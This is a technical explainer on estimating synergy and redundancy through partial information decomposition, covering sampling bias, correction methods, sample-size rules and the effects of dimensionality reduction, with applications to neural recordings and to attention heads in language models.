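Suppose a researcher has 10,000 samples from a continuous distribution with very high mutual information. Imagine a second system that samples only from a fixed pool of ten billion source–target pairs, drawn in advance from that distribution. Its mutual information can't exceed log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33 bits, because it has only ten billion possible outcomes. But 10,000 draws from the pool have only about a 0.5% chance of including the same pair twice, and without a repeat they look just like draws from the original distribution. A method that reliably avoids overstating the information in the second system therefore can't report more than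 about 33 bits for the first. Doubling the sample raises this limit by only 2 bits.

Much larger values are still possible, but they depend on a model of the data. If M and X each have 100 independent components, and each component of M has a correlation of 0.9 with its counterpart in X, the Gaussian formula gives 120 bits. 10,000 samples are enough to estimate those correlations well, so the value is sound if the variables are Gaussian, but the samples alone can't establish that they are. Flows and fitted copulas also depend on assumptions about what shapes the distribution can take, and a diffusion model depends on how its network generalises between samples.

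The limit has little effect when the target is a label, since ten classes have an entropy of at most 3.3 bits, but it matters when the target is a layer or a future state. InfoNCE estimates also cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, because they are based on picking the right partner out of the batch. With 256 candidates, the ceiling is 8 bits. Suppose X and Y each have 10 bits about the target and together have 15, so that MMI gives 10 bits of redundancy and 5 of synergy. If all three estimates reached this ceiling, the decomposition would give 8 bits of redundancy and no synergy. Each estimate is a valid lower bound on its own mutual information, but synergy is a difference between two of them, so the synergy estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value.

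## Bias from too few samples, and how it is corrected

Plug-in estimates of information are too high on average, and synergy usually has the largest error. Suppose a source X and a target M are independent, so the true information between them is zero. In a finite sample, some values of X will still occur with some values of M slightly more or less often than independence predicts. The plug-in estimator treats these frequencies as exact, and a departure from independence in either direction gives a positive amount of information, so the errors can't cancel.

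Sampling bias is the average error of an estimate at a given sample size. Averaging over thousands of pairs of units reduces the random scatter but not the bias, so a large study can produce a precise value that is mostly bias.

### Discrete data

Panzeri and Treves (1996) proposed calculating the bias directly and subtracting it. To a first approximation, the bias depends on the number of independent ways in which the probability table can depart from independence. With R bins for the source and S values for the target, there are (S − 1)(R − 1) ways, and each adds 1/(2N ln 2) bits, or about 0.72/N. Two sources have R² combined bins, so

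bias of I(M;X) ≈ (S − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2)

bias of I(M;X,Y) ≈ (S − 1)(R² − 1) / (2N ln 2).

Suppose M, X and Y are independent, each has four equally likely values, and we take 64 samples. M and a single source can depart from independence in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, which gives an approximate bias of 0.10 bits. M and the pair (X, Y) can do so in 3 × 15 = 45 ways, which gives 0.51 bits. The exact biases are higher, at 0.11 and 0.60 bits, because the approximation omits terms that matter in small samples.

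The co-information (synergy minus redundancy) is biased upward by about 0.51 − 0.10 − 0.10 ≈ 0.3 bits. Every measure that obeys the three equations will therefore give, on average, about 0.3 bits more synergy than redundancy in these data, although the true value of both is zero.

Lorenz and colleagues worked out how the bias divides between synergy and redundancy. Only synergy includes the bias of the full table of M, X and Y, because synergy is the joint information minus the union information, while redundancy is the sum of the single-source informations minus the union information. Under MMI, the union information is the larger of the two single-source informations, so its bias is about as small as theirs. BROJA's union information also depends only on the two source–target pairs. They conjectured that its bias would match that of a simpler quantity, the joint information the sources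 would have if they were independent of each other for each value of the target, and their simulations supported this.

| Quantity | How the bias grows |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | at most S·R/N |
| Synergy of two sources | S·R²/N |
| Three-way synergy | S·R³/N |

Doubling the number of bins therefore at most doubles the bias of redundancy, but it roughly quadruples the bias of two-source synergy and multiplies the bias of three-way synergy, the information available only from all three sources together, by about eight. Adding a third four-bin source to the example gives a first-order joint bias of 2.13 bits, which is impossible because M has only 2 bits of entropy. The approximation fails here because 64 samples can't fill a table of 256 cells.

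The bias is also larger when the true information is low. If the sources depend strongly on the target, many combinations of their values never occur, so a false relationship has fewer ways to arise by chance. Weak synergy is the hardest to measure because its bias is largest, both in bits and as a proportion of the true value.

### Gaussian data

In a Gaussian PID, the bias comes from chance correlations between the sources and the target. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix and Optimal Estimation*, give the average error in the natural logarithm of a sample covariance matrix's determinant. For p Gaussian variables and N independent samples, it is

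Σ [ψ((N − k)/2) − ln((N − 1)/2)], for k from 1 to p,

where ψ is the digamma function, which also appears in the KSG estimator. The error is negative, so on average the sample has too small a determinant. A Gaussian's entropy contains half the log determinant, so the bias of the entropy is half this sum. The preprint by Venkatesh and colleagues prints the entropy correction without the factor of one half, which would make it twice as large as it should be.

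The joint information is H(M) + H(X,Y) − H(M,X,Y). Combining the three entropy biases and converting to bits gives

bias of I(M;X,Y) = 1/(2 ln 2) × Σ [ψ((N − k)/2) − ψ((N − k − d_X − d_Y)/2)], for k from 1 to d_M,

where d_M, d_X and d_Y are the numbers of dimensions. Leaving out d_Y gives the bias of I(M;X). The true information does not appear in the formula, so unlike in the discrete case, the bias is the same for strong and weak relationships.

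The next table gives the bias in bits when M, X and Y each have 20 dimensions. The last column is the joint bias minus the two single-source biases, which equals the bias of synergy minus the bias of redundancy.

| Samples | Joint information | Each single source | Extra bias of synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 22.55 | 7.06 | 8.42 |
| 128 | 6.09 | 2.73 | 0.64 |
| 256 | 2.58 | 1.23 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

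With many samples, each pairing of a target dimension with a source dimension adds about 0.72/N bits of bias. The two sources together have as many pairings as the two have separately, so synergy and redundancy receive almost the same bias. The discrete table can also contain chance relationships that involve the target and both sources at once, like the exclusive-or, and these favour synergy. A Gaussian distribution has no such relationships. Its synergy becomes much more biased than its redundancy only when the number of samples approaches the total number of variables, which is 60 here.

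The bias is often far larger than the random error. Cai and colleagues' results imply that with four samples per variable, the typical random error in a corrected entropy is only about half a bit, however many variables there are. They also proved that no method can estimate the log determinant consistently when there are more variables than samples, even if the researcher knows that the variables are independent and have equal variances.

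### Four ways to correct the estimate

The first-order formula for discrete data depends on the number of bins that can occur, which the researcher has to estimate. *Multivariate information theoretic methods for the analysis of neural network function* (Lorenz, 2025) describes a version that estimates this number with a Bayesian procedure, but that version applies only to entropy and mutual information. No equivalent formula exists for BROJA's union information, so Lorenz and colleagues estimate the bias of synergy from the data.

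**Quadratic extrapolation** uses the fact that the bias shrinks as the sample grows. The researcher calculates synergy from all the data, then randomly splits the data into halves and quarters and calculates the average synergy for each size. A quadratic curve in 1/N through the three values gives the estimate for an infinite sample:

corrected value = (8 × full − 6 × half + quarter) / 3.

If the three values are 0.30, 0.42 and 0.68 bits, the corrected synergy is 0.19 bits. Lorenz and colleagues repeat the procedure with 20 random splits and average the results. The remaining error is mostly upward, because the curve omits higher-order terms that also inflate the estimate. The method does not suit Gaussian estimates, because their bias does not follow a polynomial in 1/N.

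**Shuffle subtraction** measures bias by randomly permuting the target values across samples while keeping each X with its own Y. This preserves the relationship between the sources but removes any real relationship to the target, so any synergy that remains in the estimate is bias. The researcher averages this bias over 20 permutations and subtracts the average from the original estimate.

For discrete data, shuffle subtraction tends to remove too much, because the bias is larger when there is no information. If synergy remains positive after the subtraction, that is good evidence that some of it is real. For Gaussian data, the biases of synergy and redundancy rise slightly with the amount of information, so the subtraction tends to remove too little.

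**Resampling**, or the parametric bootstrap, keeps the estimated relationship between the activations and the target. The researcher fits a distribution to the data, draws new datasets of N samples from it, and calculates the synergy of each. The bias is estimated as the average of these values minus the known synergy of the fitted distribution. For Gaussian data, the corrected synergy and redundancy are usually slightly too low. For discrete data, the error is in the same direction as with quadratic extrapolation but larger.

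**The merged correction** averages shuffle subtraction with a second method whose error has the opposite sign. The second method is quadratic extrapolation for discrete data and resampling for Gaussian data.

| Correction | Remaining error in synergy, discrete | Remaining error in synergy, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic extrapolation | mostly upward | unsuitable |
| Shuffle subtraction | mostly downward | mostly upward |
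| Resampling | upward, larger than extrapolation | mostly downward |
| Merged | small | small |

Correcting all four parts separately can produce values that no longer add up. Lorenz and colleagues instead correct the synergy, the joint information and the two single-source informations, and obtain the other parts by subtraction. Corrected values can still be negative when the true value is close to zero. Setting these to zero before averaging would bring back an upward bias.

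They tested the corrections on simulated pairs of neurons whose true decomposition they could calculate. Each neuron's spike count was the sum of a private random count, which depended on the stimulus, and a random count that both neurons shared. By adjusting these counts, they made systems with high synergy, high redundancy, very little of either, or some of every part of the decomposition. With 512 samples, the merged correction kept errors small with up to six bins per source and six stimuli, while uncorrected errors were small only with two bins per source and two stimuli.

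This test somewhat favours the merged correction. For discrete data, the weights of its two components depend on the amount of information, and Lorenz and colleagues fitted that dependence to the same four kinds of simulated system. However, equal weights performed only slightly worse, so the fitting can't explain much of the improvement. For Gaussian data, Lorenz and colleagues always used equal weights.

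The corrections also worked in their simulations of three-source decompositions under MMI. They tested BROJA, MMI and I_min, but not the shared-exclusions measure or neural estimators such as flows. They expect the corrections to work with other measures, because none of the procedures depends on a particular definition of redundancy.

### The proportional correction

Venkatesh and colleagues had proposed an earlier correction for Gaussian PID. They calculate the bias of the joint information with a formula, then assume that the same fraction of the union information is bias:

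corrected union = union × (1 − bias of joint information / joint information).

The assumption is wrong in general, because the union information depends only on the source–target pairs and usually has a smaller bias. Suppose the estimated joint information is 3 bits, of which 1 bit is bias, and the estimated union information is 1.5 bits, of which 0.3 bits is bias. The true synergy is then 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 bits. The proportional correction removes a third of both estimates, which gives a synergy of 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Synergy and redundancy are therefore both 0.2 bits too high, and each source's unique information is 0.2 bits too low.

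In Lorenz and colleagues' simulations, the error remaining after this correction could reach 30–40% of the true joint information, and it persisted in large samples. But in Venkatesh and colleagues' own earlier tests, the corrected values appeared unbiased.

Two differences may explain the disagreement. Venkatesh and colleagues used ten dimensions per variable in their main tests, whereas Lorenz and colleagues used 20 and added noise that lowered the true information, so the bias was a larger share of the total. The original procedure also adjusts the corrected union information so that no part is negative. This adjustment can correct the error in a system with almost nothing but redundancy, because the union information should then equal the information in a single source, but not in a system where all four parts are well above zero.

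### How many samples are enough

Lorenz and colleagues give rules for how many samples, N, are enough for their bias corrections to work. For discrete data, the rule is N > 4SR². For Gaussian data with d dimensions in each source and in the target, it is N > 12d, or four samples for each of the 3d variables. Above these thresholds, the corrections left only small errors in the simulations. Meeting a threshold does not mean that a researcher can skip the correction.

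For discrete data at the threshold, the first-order joint bias is at most about 0.18 bits, however many cells there are. That may be negligible if the joint information is 2 bits, but not if it is 0.05 bits. The table shows the formulas applied to a target with ten labels and 1,000 samples.

| Bins per source | First-order joint bias (bits) | Single-source bias (bits) | Samples the rule requires |
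|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 360 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 4,000 |
| 30 | 5.84 | 0.19 | 36,000 |

The value for 30 bins exceeds 3.3 bits, the maximum entropy of ten labels, so the first-order formula is useless there. Quadratic extrapolation cannot be trusted there either, because it relies on the same kind of expansion in 1/N.

The discrete rule requires very large samples for groups of units. Ten binary units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. With ten such units in each source and ten labels, the rule requires 4 × 10 × 1,024² ≈ 42 million samples. MNIST's 60,000 training images would allow at most 38 patterns per source, enough for five binary units but not six.

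The Gaussian rule requires far fewer samples, because the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of units rather than exponentially. If the sources and target each have ten dimensions, the rule requires only 120 samples. If they each have 4,096, a plausible width for a layer of a language model, it requires about 49,000.

Applying the rule to such wide layers is an extrapolation, since the main simulations had about 20 dimensions per variable. At the Gaussian threshold, the joint bias is about 0.14 bits per target dimension, which adds up to less than 3 bits for 20 dimensions but about 565 bits for 4,096. A correction that missed 2% of the bias would leave an error of about 0.06 bits in the first case and 11 bits in the second. Researchers working with wide layers should therefore test the correction on simulated data of the same size, even if N exceeds 12d.

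### Corrections that reversed the order

Lorenz and colleagues applied their corrections to three datasets of spiking neurons. In each, they used discrete BROJA with two simultaneously recorded neurons as the sources. The first dataset came from the auditory cortex of mice hearing low or high tones. The second came from the hippocampus of mice moving along a virtual track divided into 12 positions. The third came from a monkey listening to natural sounds, which the researchers divided into 399 segments of 50 milliseconds.

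The table includes the first-order joint bias that the formula gives for each dataset. The last column shows how much synergy the merged and other corrections removed, as a percentage of the synergy that remained.

| Recording | Neuron pairs | S | R | Mean samples per session | First-order joint bias (bits) | Synergy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse auditory cortex | 6,209 | 2 | 3 | 140 | 0.04 | about 60% |
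| Mouse hippocampus | 36,158 | 12 | 2 | 870 | 0.03 | about 200% |
| Monkey auditory cortex | 83 | 399 | 2 | 43,092 | 0.02 | about 800% |

In both auditory datasets, synergy was larger than redundancy before correction and smaller afterwards, so the plug-in co-information had the wrong sign on average. In the hippocampus, the uncorrected synergy estimate was about three times too high. Redundancy hardly changed in any of the datasets. The quadratic, shuffle and merged corrections gave similar results. When Lorenz and colleagues used only half the data, the uncorrected values changed noticeably but the corrected values stayed almost the same.

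All three datasets satisfied the sample-size rule, but the monkey recordings, which had by far the most samples, had the largest relative error. Their more than 43,000 samples were spread over 399 sounds, and two neurons, each reduced to two activity levels, carried very little information about which sound was playing. A bias of a few hundredths of a bit therefore made the synergy appear nine times as large as it was. Pairs of individual units in a neural network may present the same problem if each unit is only weakly related to the target.

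### Tokens and time points

The formulas, corrections and sample-size rules all assume independent samples, but successive tokens in a language model's response are rarely independent. Two activations that both drift slowly can rise and fall together for a long stretch by chance, and a few such stretches can produce a strong false correlation.

Suppose two unrelated activations each have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 0.81 between tokens two apart, 0.73 between tokens three apart, and so on. Chance correlations between the two activations are then typically as large as they would be with about one ninth as many independent samples. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used a 100-token response for each prompt in their attention-head study, and with this much correlation between tokens, such a response would be worth only ten or eleven independent samples in this respect.

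Shuffling individual tokens underestimates the bias when the target drifts slowly through the text. Shuffling breaks up this drift, so the shuffled data have weaker chance correlations than the real data, and subtracting their estimate removes too little bias. Resampling has the same weakness if it draws independent samples from the fitted distribution. Quadratic extrapolation also fails if it uses a random half of the tokens, because they still cover nearly all the same stretches of text, so the bias changes less than it would if the tokens were independent.

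Some of these problems have simple remedies. A researcher can take one token from each prompt, though this makes the sample much smaller. Alternatively, they can swap whole sequences of target values between prompts, which preserves the drift within each sequence, and split the data by prompt when extrapolating. Swapping sequences still leaves some real information if activations depend on position in the response, since the first token of one response would then resemble the first token of another.

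The same problem occurs with brain scans. The fourth dataset Lorenz and colleagues used contains functional MRI (fMRI) recordings from 100 people at rest. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Lorenz and colleagues drew 15,000 sets of brain regions, with 20 regions in each source and 20 in the target, and used Gaussian BROJA to measure the information the sources carry about the target one frame later. With 256 frames, just above the 240 the rule requires, the bias was about 35% of the corrected value for synergy and 10% for redundancy.

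If the frames were independent, the two biases would differ by no more than about 0.12 bits under the exact formula. The percentages therefore differ mostly because there is more redundancy, not because the bias is much smaller.

However, the frames are only 0.72 seconds apart, and the processing had removed all fluctuations faster than 0.09 cycles per second. One cycle at that frequency lasts about 15 frames. By a standard estimate (twice the range of remaining frequencies times the duration), even the full recording of 1,189 frames has only about 140 independent values per region, well below 240. Lorenz and colleagues took the agreement between the corrections as a sign that they had worked. But shuffling and resampling both treat the frames as independent, so they could agree and still leave much of the bias.

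Their conclusion that earlier reports of synergy between brain regions are not due to bias is safer for analyses with one number per region. With 140 independent values, the joint bias for a one-dimensional target and two one-dimensional sources is only about 0.01 bits.

### A correction with thousands of dimensions

Shuffle subtraction and resampling repeat the decomposition dozens of times, which Eigen-PID makes practical for large Gaussian systems. Sheelo and colleagues used Eigen-PID to apply the merged correction to fMRI responses from eight people, who each viewed between 8,779 and 9,841 natural images. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, and the target was either left or right hV4, a later visual area. Each sample was the response to a different image, so the samples were less closely related than successive frames in a scan of a resting brain.

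The analysis used the exact formula to correct the mutual informations and the average of 20 permutations and 20 resampled datasets to correct the union information. The whole analysis, which required 656 decompositions, took 14.5 minutes, compared with a projected 21 days for Thin-PID.

The table gives averages over the eight people, in bits.

| Target | Joint information: uncorrected | Joint information: corrected | Synergy: uncorrected | Synergy: corrected |
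|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left hV4 | 242.2 | 115.1 | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| Right hV4 | 240.7 | 116.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 |

More than half of the estimated joint information and about two thirds of the estimated synergy were bias. Sheelo and colleagues checked this by shuffling the target responses so that they no longer matched the sources. The uncorrected method still gave an average of 127.2 bits of joint information for left hV4 and 124.6 bits for right hV4, and synergy was the largest part.

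The shuffled result also confirms the factor of one half in the entropy formula. The formula predicts a joint bias of 127 bits for left hV4, averaged over the eight people. Without the factor, it would predict 254 bits, which is more than the total information estimated from the real data.

After correction, redundancy was the largest part, at 51.4 bits for left hV4 and 52.0 for right hV4. Unlike in the auditory datasets, the correction did not change whether synergy or redundancy was larger. For left hV4, the exact formula gives synergy only about 11 bits more bias than redundancy, and corrected redundancy exceeds corrected synergy by about 28 bits, so redundancy must have been about 17 bits larger before correction. The correction lowered redundancy by about 39 bits, so the rule that redundancy has little bias does not hold for Gaussian data with this many dimensions.

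These analyses had between 2.7 and 3.4 samples per variable, fewer than the four that Lorenz and colleagues recommend. Even so, the correction brought every part of the shuffled decomposition to within about 1 bit of zero on average. The remaining error came from resampling, which removed too little from the union information. Correcting the union information with permutations alone reduced the average errors to 0.11 bits or less.

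The shuffled data are an easy test for the permutation method, because the method itself estimates the bias by shuffling. This test shows that the correction works when the true information is zero, but not that it divides 115 bits correctly among the four parts. Sheelo and colleagues say that neuroscientific conclusions would require validation at these sample sizes and dimensions, as well as checks on whether the responses are Gaussian. One such validation would be to test the correction on simulated Gaussian data with the same dimensions and a known decomposition.

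## Reducing thousands of activations to a few variables

Few studies decompose thousands of variables at once, as Sheelo and colleagues did with brain scans. Most first replace each source with a summary, such as ten principal components or a single number, because estimation with fewer variables requires fewer samples and can use more estimators. They then decompose the summaries, and the result can differ greatly from the decomposition of the original activations, even with a perfect estimator and unlimited data.

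### How a summary changes the decomposition

Let S be a summary that a researcher calculates from the source X alone. The data processing inequality states that S cannot carry more information about the target than X does:

I(M;S) ≤ I(M;X).

The proof is short. Someone who already has X learns nothing more about M from S, so I(M;X,S) = I(M;X). Splitting the same quantity the other way gives I(M;X,S) = I(M;S) + I(M;X|S). Therefore

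I(M;S) = I(M;X) − I(M;X|S).

The last term is the information the summary loses, and it is never negative. The same reasoning applies to a pair of summaries and to a summary of the target, so no summary can raise the joint information or either single-source information.

The individual parts have no such guarantee. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common reduction method, finds the direction in which a source varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The researcher keeps the first few components. Suppose X has two units with activations A + U and A − U, where A is Gaussian noise with variance 99 and U is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Y has two units, B + V and B − V, built in the same way from independent variables. The target M is 1 if U and V differ and 0 if they agree. Half the difference between X's two units is U,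 and half the difference between Y's is V, so the sources together determine M. Neither source alone gives any information about M, so the 1 bit they provide together is all synergy.

The first principal component of X is proportional to the sum of its units, 2A. It accounts for 99% of the variance in X but carries no information about M. If the researcher keeps only the first component of each source, every part of the decomposition is zero. Rescaling the units to equal variance, a common precaution, doesn't help, because their variances are already equal. The same loss can occur without an exclusive-or. If U were the target plus some noise and V were a copy of that noise, subtracting V from U would recover the target, but the first components alone would not be enough to recover it.

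A summary can also turn redundancy into synergy, as binning did in an earlier example. Suppose the sources X and Y are vectors, and the direction of each shows whether M is 0 or 1. X is short or long at random. Y has the same length as X when M is 0 and the other length when M is 1. Either direction alone determines M, so the full bit is redundant. If the researcher keeps only the lengths, neither alone gives any information about M, but the two together determine it, so the full bit becomes synergy.

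Reducing the target can create both redundancy and synergy. This happens, for example, when the target M consists of two independent fair bits, each source copies one of them, and M is replaced with a single bit that is 1 only when both bits are 1. The table gives BROJA values in bits before and after each reduction.

| Reduction | Joint information | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component of each source | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
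| Length of each vector | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Two-bit target replaced by one bit | 2 → 0.81 | 0 → 0.31 | 0 → 0.50 |

MMI gives the same values as BROJA in the first two rows. In the third row, MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy before the reduction, and the same values as BROJA after it.

Summarising the sources can never increase redundancy under MMI or BROJA. MMI's redundancy is the smaller of two mutual informations, and neither can rise. BROJA's redundancy is the information in Y for which X could substitute, and a summary of X can't substitute for more than X can. Synergy can rise or fall. After the sources are reduced, a finding of high redundancy is therefore more reliable than a finding of high synergy, provided that the target is unchanged and the estimates are accurate.

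One way to test the choice of target is to repeat the analysis with different targets. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment on groups of language-model agents in which the analysis used three targets: the joint future state of two agents, the group's error, and a first principal component.

### Principal components of images and brain recordings

PCA selects directions by their variance in the source, without reference to the target. *Relative Information Loss in the PCA* (2012) shows that discarding dimensions causes the same relative loss of information about the original data whether or not PCA is applied first. PCA therefore has an advantage only if the high-variance directions are the ones that matter.

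In image data, low-variance directions can matter too. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) split the principal components of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into bands of ten consecutive components. The first band had the most information about the class, but much later bands still had some. Pairs of bands had high redundancy and synergy and very little unique information. Because of the redundancy, dropping the later bands may do little harm to a classifier, but it would remove the synergy between early and late bands.

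In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many variables by a few hidden factors. They drew data from random mixtures of Gaussians, fitted models with different numbers of factors, and measured the balance of synergy and redundancy among the variables themselves, without a separate target. With fewer factors, the balance shifted towards redundancy, and the shift was larger for 30 variables than for nine. Total structure also fell, so the shift probably came from losing synergy rather than gaining redundancy. The same happened when they started from random Gaussian covariance matrices, so the non-Gaussian data did not cause the shift.

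These systems were random, and the paper also shows that synergy almost always dominates large random systems. Whether it also dominates real brains and networks is unknown, so the size of the loss may differ there. *The topology of synergy* supports the same conclusion with real fMRI data. It compared the share of variance in the first principal component with the balance of synergy and redundancy, and concluded that low-dimensional summaries fail to represent synergistic structure. This makes sense because variables that move together produce a dominant component, while synergy need not produce large shared variation.

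Venkatesh and colleagues applied PCA to recordings of individual neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The mice saw repeated 250-millisecond flashes of one of eight natural scenes and received water if they licked when the scene changed. The target was activity in the primary visual cortex, and the sources were two higher visual areas. For every 50-millisecond interval after a flash began, the researchers kept only the top ten principal components of each area so that they had enough samples for the estimate, then calculated Gaussian BROJA with their proportional bias correction.

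Across about 40 mice, the two higher areas had more redundant information about the primary area when the image had just changed than when it had repeated. Redundancy also stayed high slightly longer after a change. Both effects remained when the researchers divided redundancy by the joint information, so they did not come only from an increase in total information. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the visual cortex passes information on more robustly when it matters for behaviour.

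They repeated the analysis with 20 components per area, and the difference became larger and lasted longer. This check is useful because the minimum was 20 recorded neurons per area. In a mouse with exactly 20 neurons in an area, 20 components keep all the data and only rotate it, which doesn't affect the Gaussian formulas. A third higher area gave a similar result. Changes were much rarer than repeats, so the researchers also drew equal numbers of each, and the difference remained.

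The comparison between changed and repeated images is more reliable than the estimated amounts of redundancy and synergy. Redundancy was the largest part of the decomposition, but Lorenz and colleagues later found that the bias correction used in the analysis can leave both redundancy and synergy too high. The analysis also reduced the target, which can create redundancy, and included only the neurons that the probes recorded.

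### Decoder outputs and learned embeddings

A decoder is a model trained to predict the target from a source, so its output is a more relevant summary of the source than a principal component is. An ideal decoder gives the exact probability of each target value given the source. Those probabilities contain all the information that the source alone has about the target, however many activations the source includes.

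Replacing X and Y with the outputs of two ideal decoders, one for each source, leaves redundancy and both unique informations unchanged under MMI and BROJA. The joint information can still fall, and synergy then falls by the same amount. In the principal-component example, each decoder would always give a 50% chance that M is 1, so the full bit of synergy would disappear. The synergy measured from decoder outputs is therefore a lower bound on the true amount, and finding none is only weak evidence that the original sources have none.

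Real decoders are imperfect, and if two of them miss different details, each output may supply what the other has lost, which creates false synergy. A decoder trained and evaluated on the same samples can also memorise target values. Its output then depends on those values as well as the source, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply.

Results from learned embeddings vary more, because they depend on what the embedding was trained to preserve. Halder and colleagues studied written reasoning by sorting text embeddings into categories, so two steps with different meanings could end up with the same value. Zhao and colleagues used flows, which are invertible and so in principle lose no information. An embedding trained on each source separately has the same weakness as a separate decoder. Training the two embeddings together to predict the target can preserve synergy, because it rewards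 keeping details that are useful only in combination.

### One number per attention head

The attention-head study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues uses one of the most drastic reductions. It follows the approach of *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, a 2022 study by Luppi and colleagues. That study found mostly redundant interactions in the brain's sensory and motor regions, and synergistic ones in networks associated with complex thought. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in language models, in four steps:

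1. They gave the models about 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar ("He go to school every day") to imagining humans who live underwater, and had them generate 100 tokens for each. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also tested DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat, using its experts (subnetworks, only some of which are active for any token) instead of its attention heads.
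2. At each token, they recorded the L2 norm, or length, of every head's output vector. Each head then had one number per token.
3. For each pair of heads, they decomposed the information that the two current values carry about the two next values. They used integrated information decomposition, which has the same sixteen components as in DIPHINE. They kept the one that is synergistic at both tokens as their measure of synergy, and the one that is redundant at both as their measure of redundancy.
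4. They combined each head's values over all its pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs of heads, which is manageable because each pair involves only four numbers per token. As Riedl and Rosas note, the scores reflect only synergy between pairs, so they miss information carried by three or more heads together.

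The norm discards the direction of a head's output, but the information the head passes to later layers depends heavily on that direction. Discarding it could hide synergy or, as in the example with directions and lengths, create it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future work use measures that account for the geometry of the outputs.

The study's methods section does not state whether the norms were treated as Gaussian or binned, and it describes no correction for sampling bias. Its formula for I_min sums over separate target values, which would suit binned data. However, the study cites a software package. According to Imperial MIND Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, the package's main function uses Gaussian formulas and MMI by default and has no setting for bias correction. These defaults aren't conclusive, since Imperial MIND Lab's *Welcome to phyid's documentation!* describes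 the package as handling both continuous and discrete data.

Other evidence also favours MMI. Riedl and Rosas state that the study used it, which carries some weight because Rosas worked on both papers. Neuroskeptic (2020), in *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?*, reports that Luppi and colleagues defined synergy with MMI in the brain study. The mention of I_min may be compatible with this, because the documentation of another software package, *partial info decomp*, describes the two measures as equivalent for Gaussian sources. However, Barrett proved that equivalence only for targets that are single numbers, and some targets here are pairs of numbers. The estimates therefore most likely used Gaussian MMI without bias correction, but the paper does not confirm it.

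If the study did use MMI, two heads that never interact can still have high synergy, like the two separate parts in the DIPHINE example. They have no redundancy because, according to BraiNets' *hoi.metrics.RedundancyphiID*, redundancy is the smallest of the four mutual informations between either head's current value and either head's next value.

For example, suppose the norms of two unrelated heads each have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens. Under the Gaussian formula, each norm has 1.20 bits of information about its own next value, so the pair gets 2.40 bits of synergy and no redundancy. If the two norms were identical, the pair would get 1.20 bits of redundancy and no synergy. The ranking may therefore partly reflect whether the heads' norms rise and fall together or vary independently. The middle layers could then stand out because their heads behave more independently,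 even if they don't combine information.

### Removing and retraining heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the scores matter for behaviour by ablating heads (removing their contribution) one after another, either from most to least synergistic or in random order. They had the intact model write a response, then fed the same text to the ablated model and compared the two models' probabilities for each next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, and averaged it over all tokens. Using the same text for both models prevents one early difference from changing all the text that follows.

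The output changed more when the synergistic heads were removed first than when heads were removed at random, and mathematical reasoning suffered disproportionately. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They updated only the synergistic core, only the redundant core, or a random subset of the model, with 5,000 training steps and five runs for each. Updating the synergistic core led to significantly higher scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given solutions, showed no such advantage.

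These experiments are good evidence that the scores identify heads that matter, which would be unlikely if the scores were mostly sampling noise. They are weaker evidence that the heads matter because of synergy. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while randomly selected heads are spread over the whole model, so some of the difference may come from the layers. Removing random heads from the same layers would be a stricter comparison.

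Ablating single heads also can't distinguish synergy from unique information, because removing a source loses both its unique information and the synergy. Removing a head that works alone and has no substitute can therefore do as much damage as removing one that works only in combination with others. Removing pairs would help, as the next table shows for two sources that carry only one kind of information, either 1 bit each or 1 bit between them.

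| Kind of information | Lost without X | Lost without Y | Lost without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to each source | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the two separate losses and subtracting the loss from removing both gives synergy minus redundancy, whichever measure one uses. In a real network, the changes in output only roughly indicate these quantities because later layers also respond to the removal, but the test would not depend on the norm.

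In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) reused the norm-based scores with small changes. They standardised each head's norms, which does not change the true mutual information, and subtracted the average redundancy score from the average synergy score instead of comparing ranks. When Qwen3-8B-Base solved school mathematics problems, the highest-scoring heads were again in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing high-scoring heads reduced accuracy most, removing random heads reduced it moderately, and removing low-scoring heads had the least effect.

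This supports the link between the scores and performance, but it does not test the reduction to norms, because both studies use it. The pattern also depended on which components were scored. When Zhang and colleagues scored only the MLPs, which along with attention are the main parts of each transformer layer, synergy rose gradually with depth. The distinct peak in the later middle layers appeared when they included attention as well.

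Their other experiments kept the full vectors. They gave the model sequences that followed the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They then trained a classifier on one vocabulary to identify the rule from what each layer added, and tested it on the other. It worked best in the middle layers, where individual words were harder to identify. This supports a special role for the middle layers without relying on norms or MMI, although the classifier measures how easily the rule can be decoded, not whether the heads hold it synergistically.

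## The growth in the number of components with the number of sources

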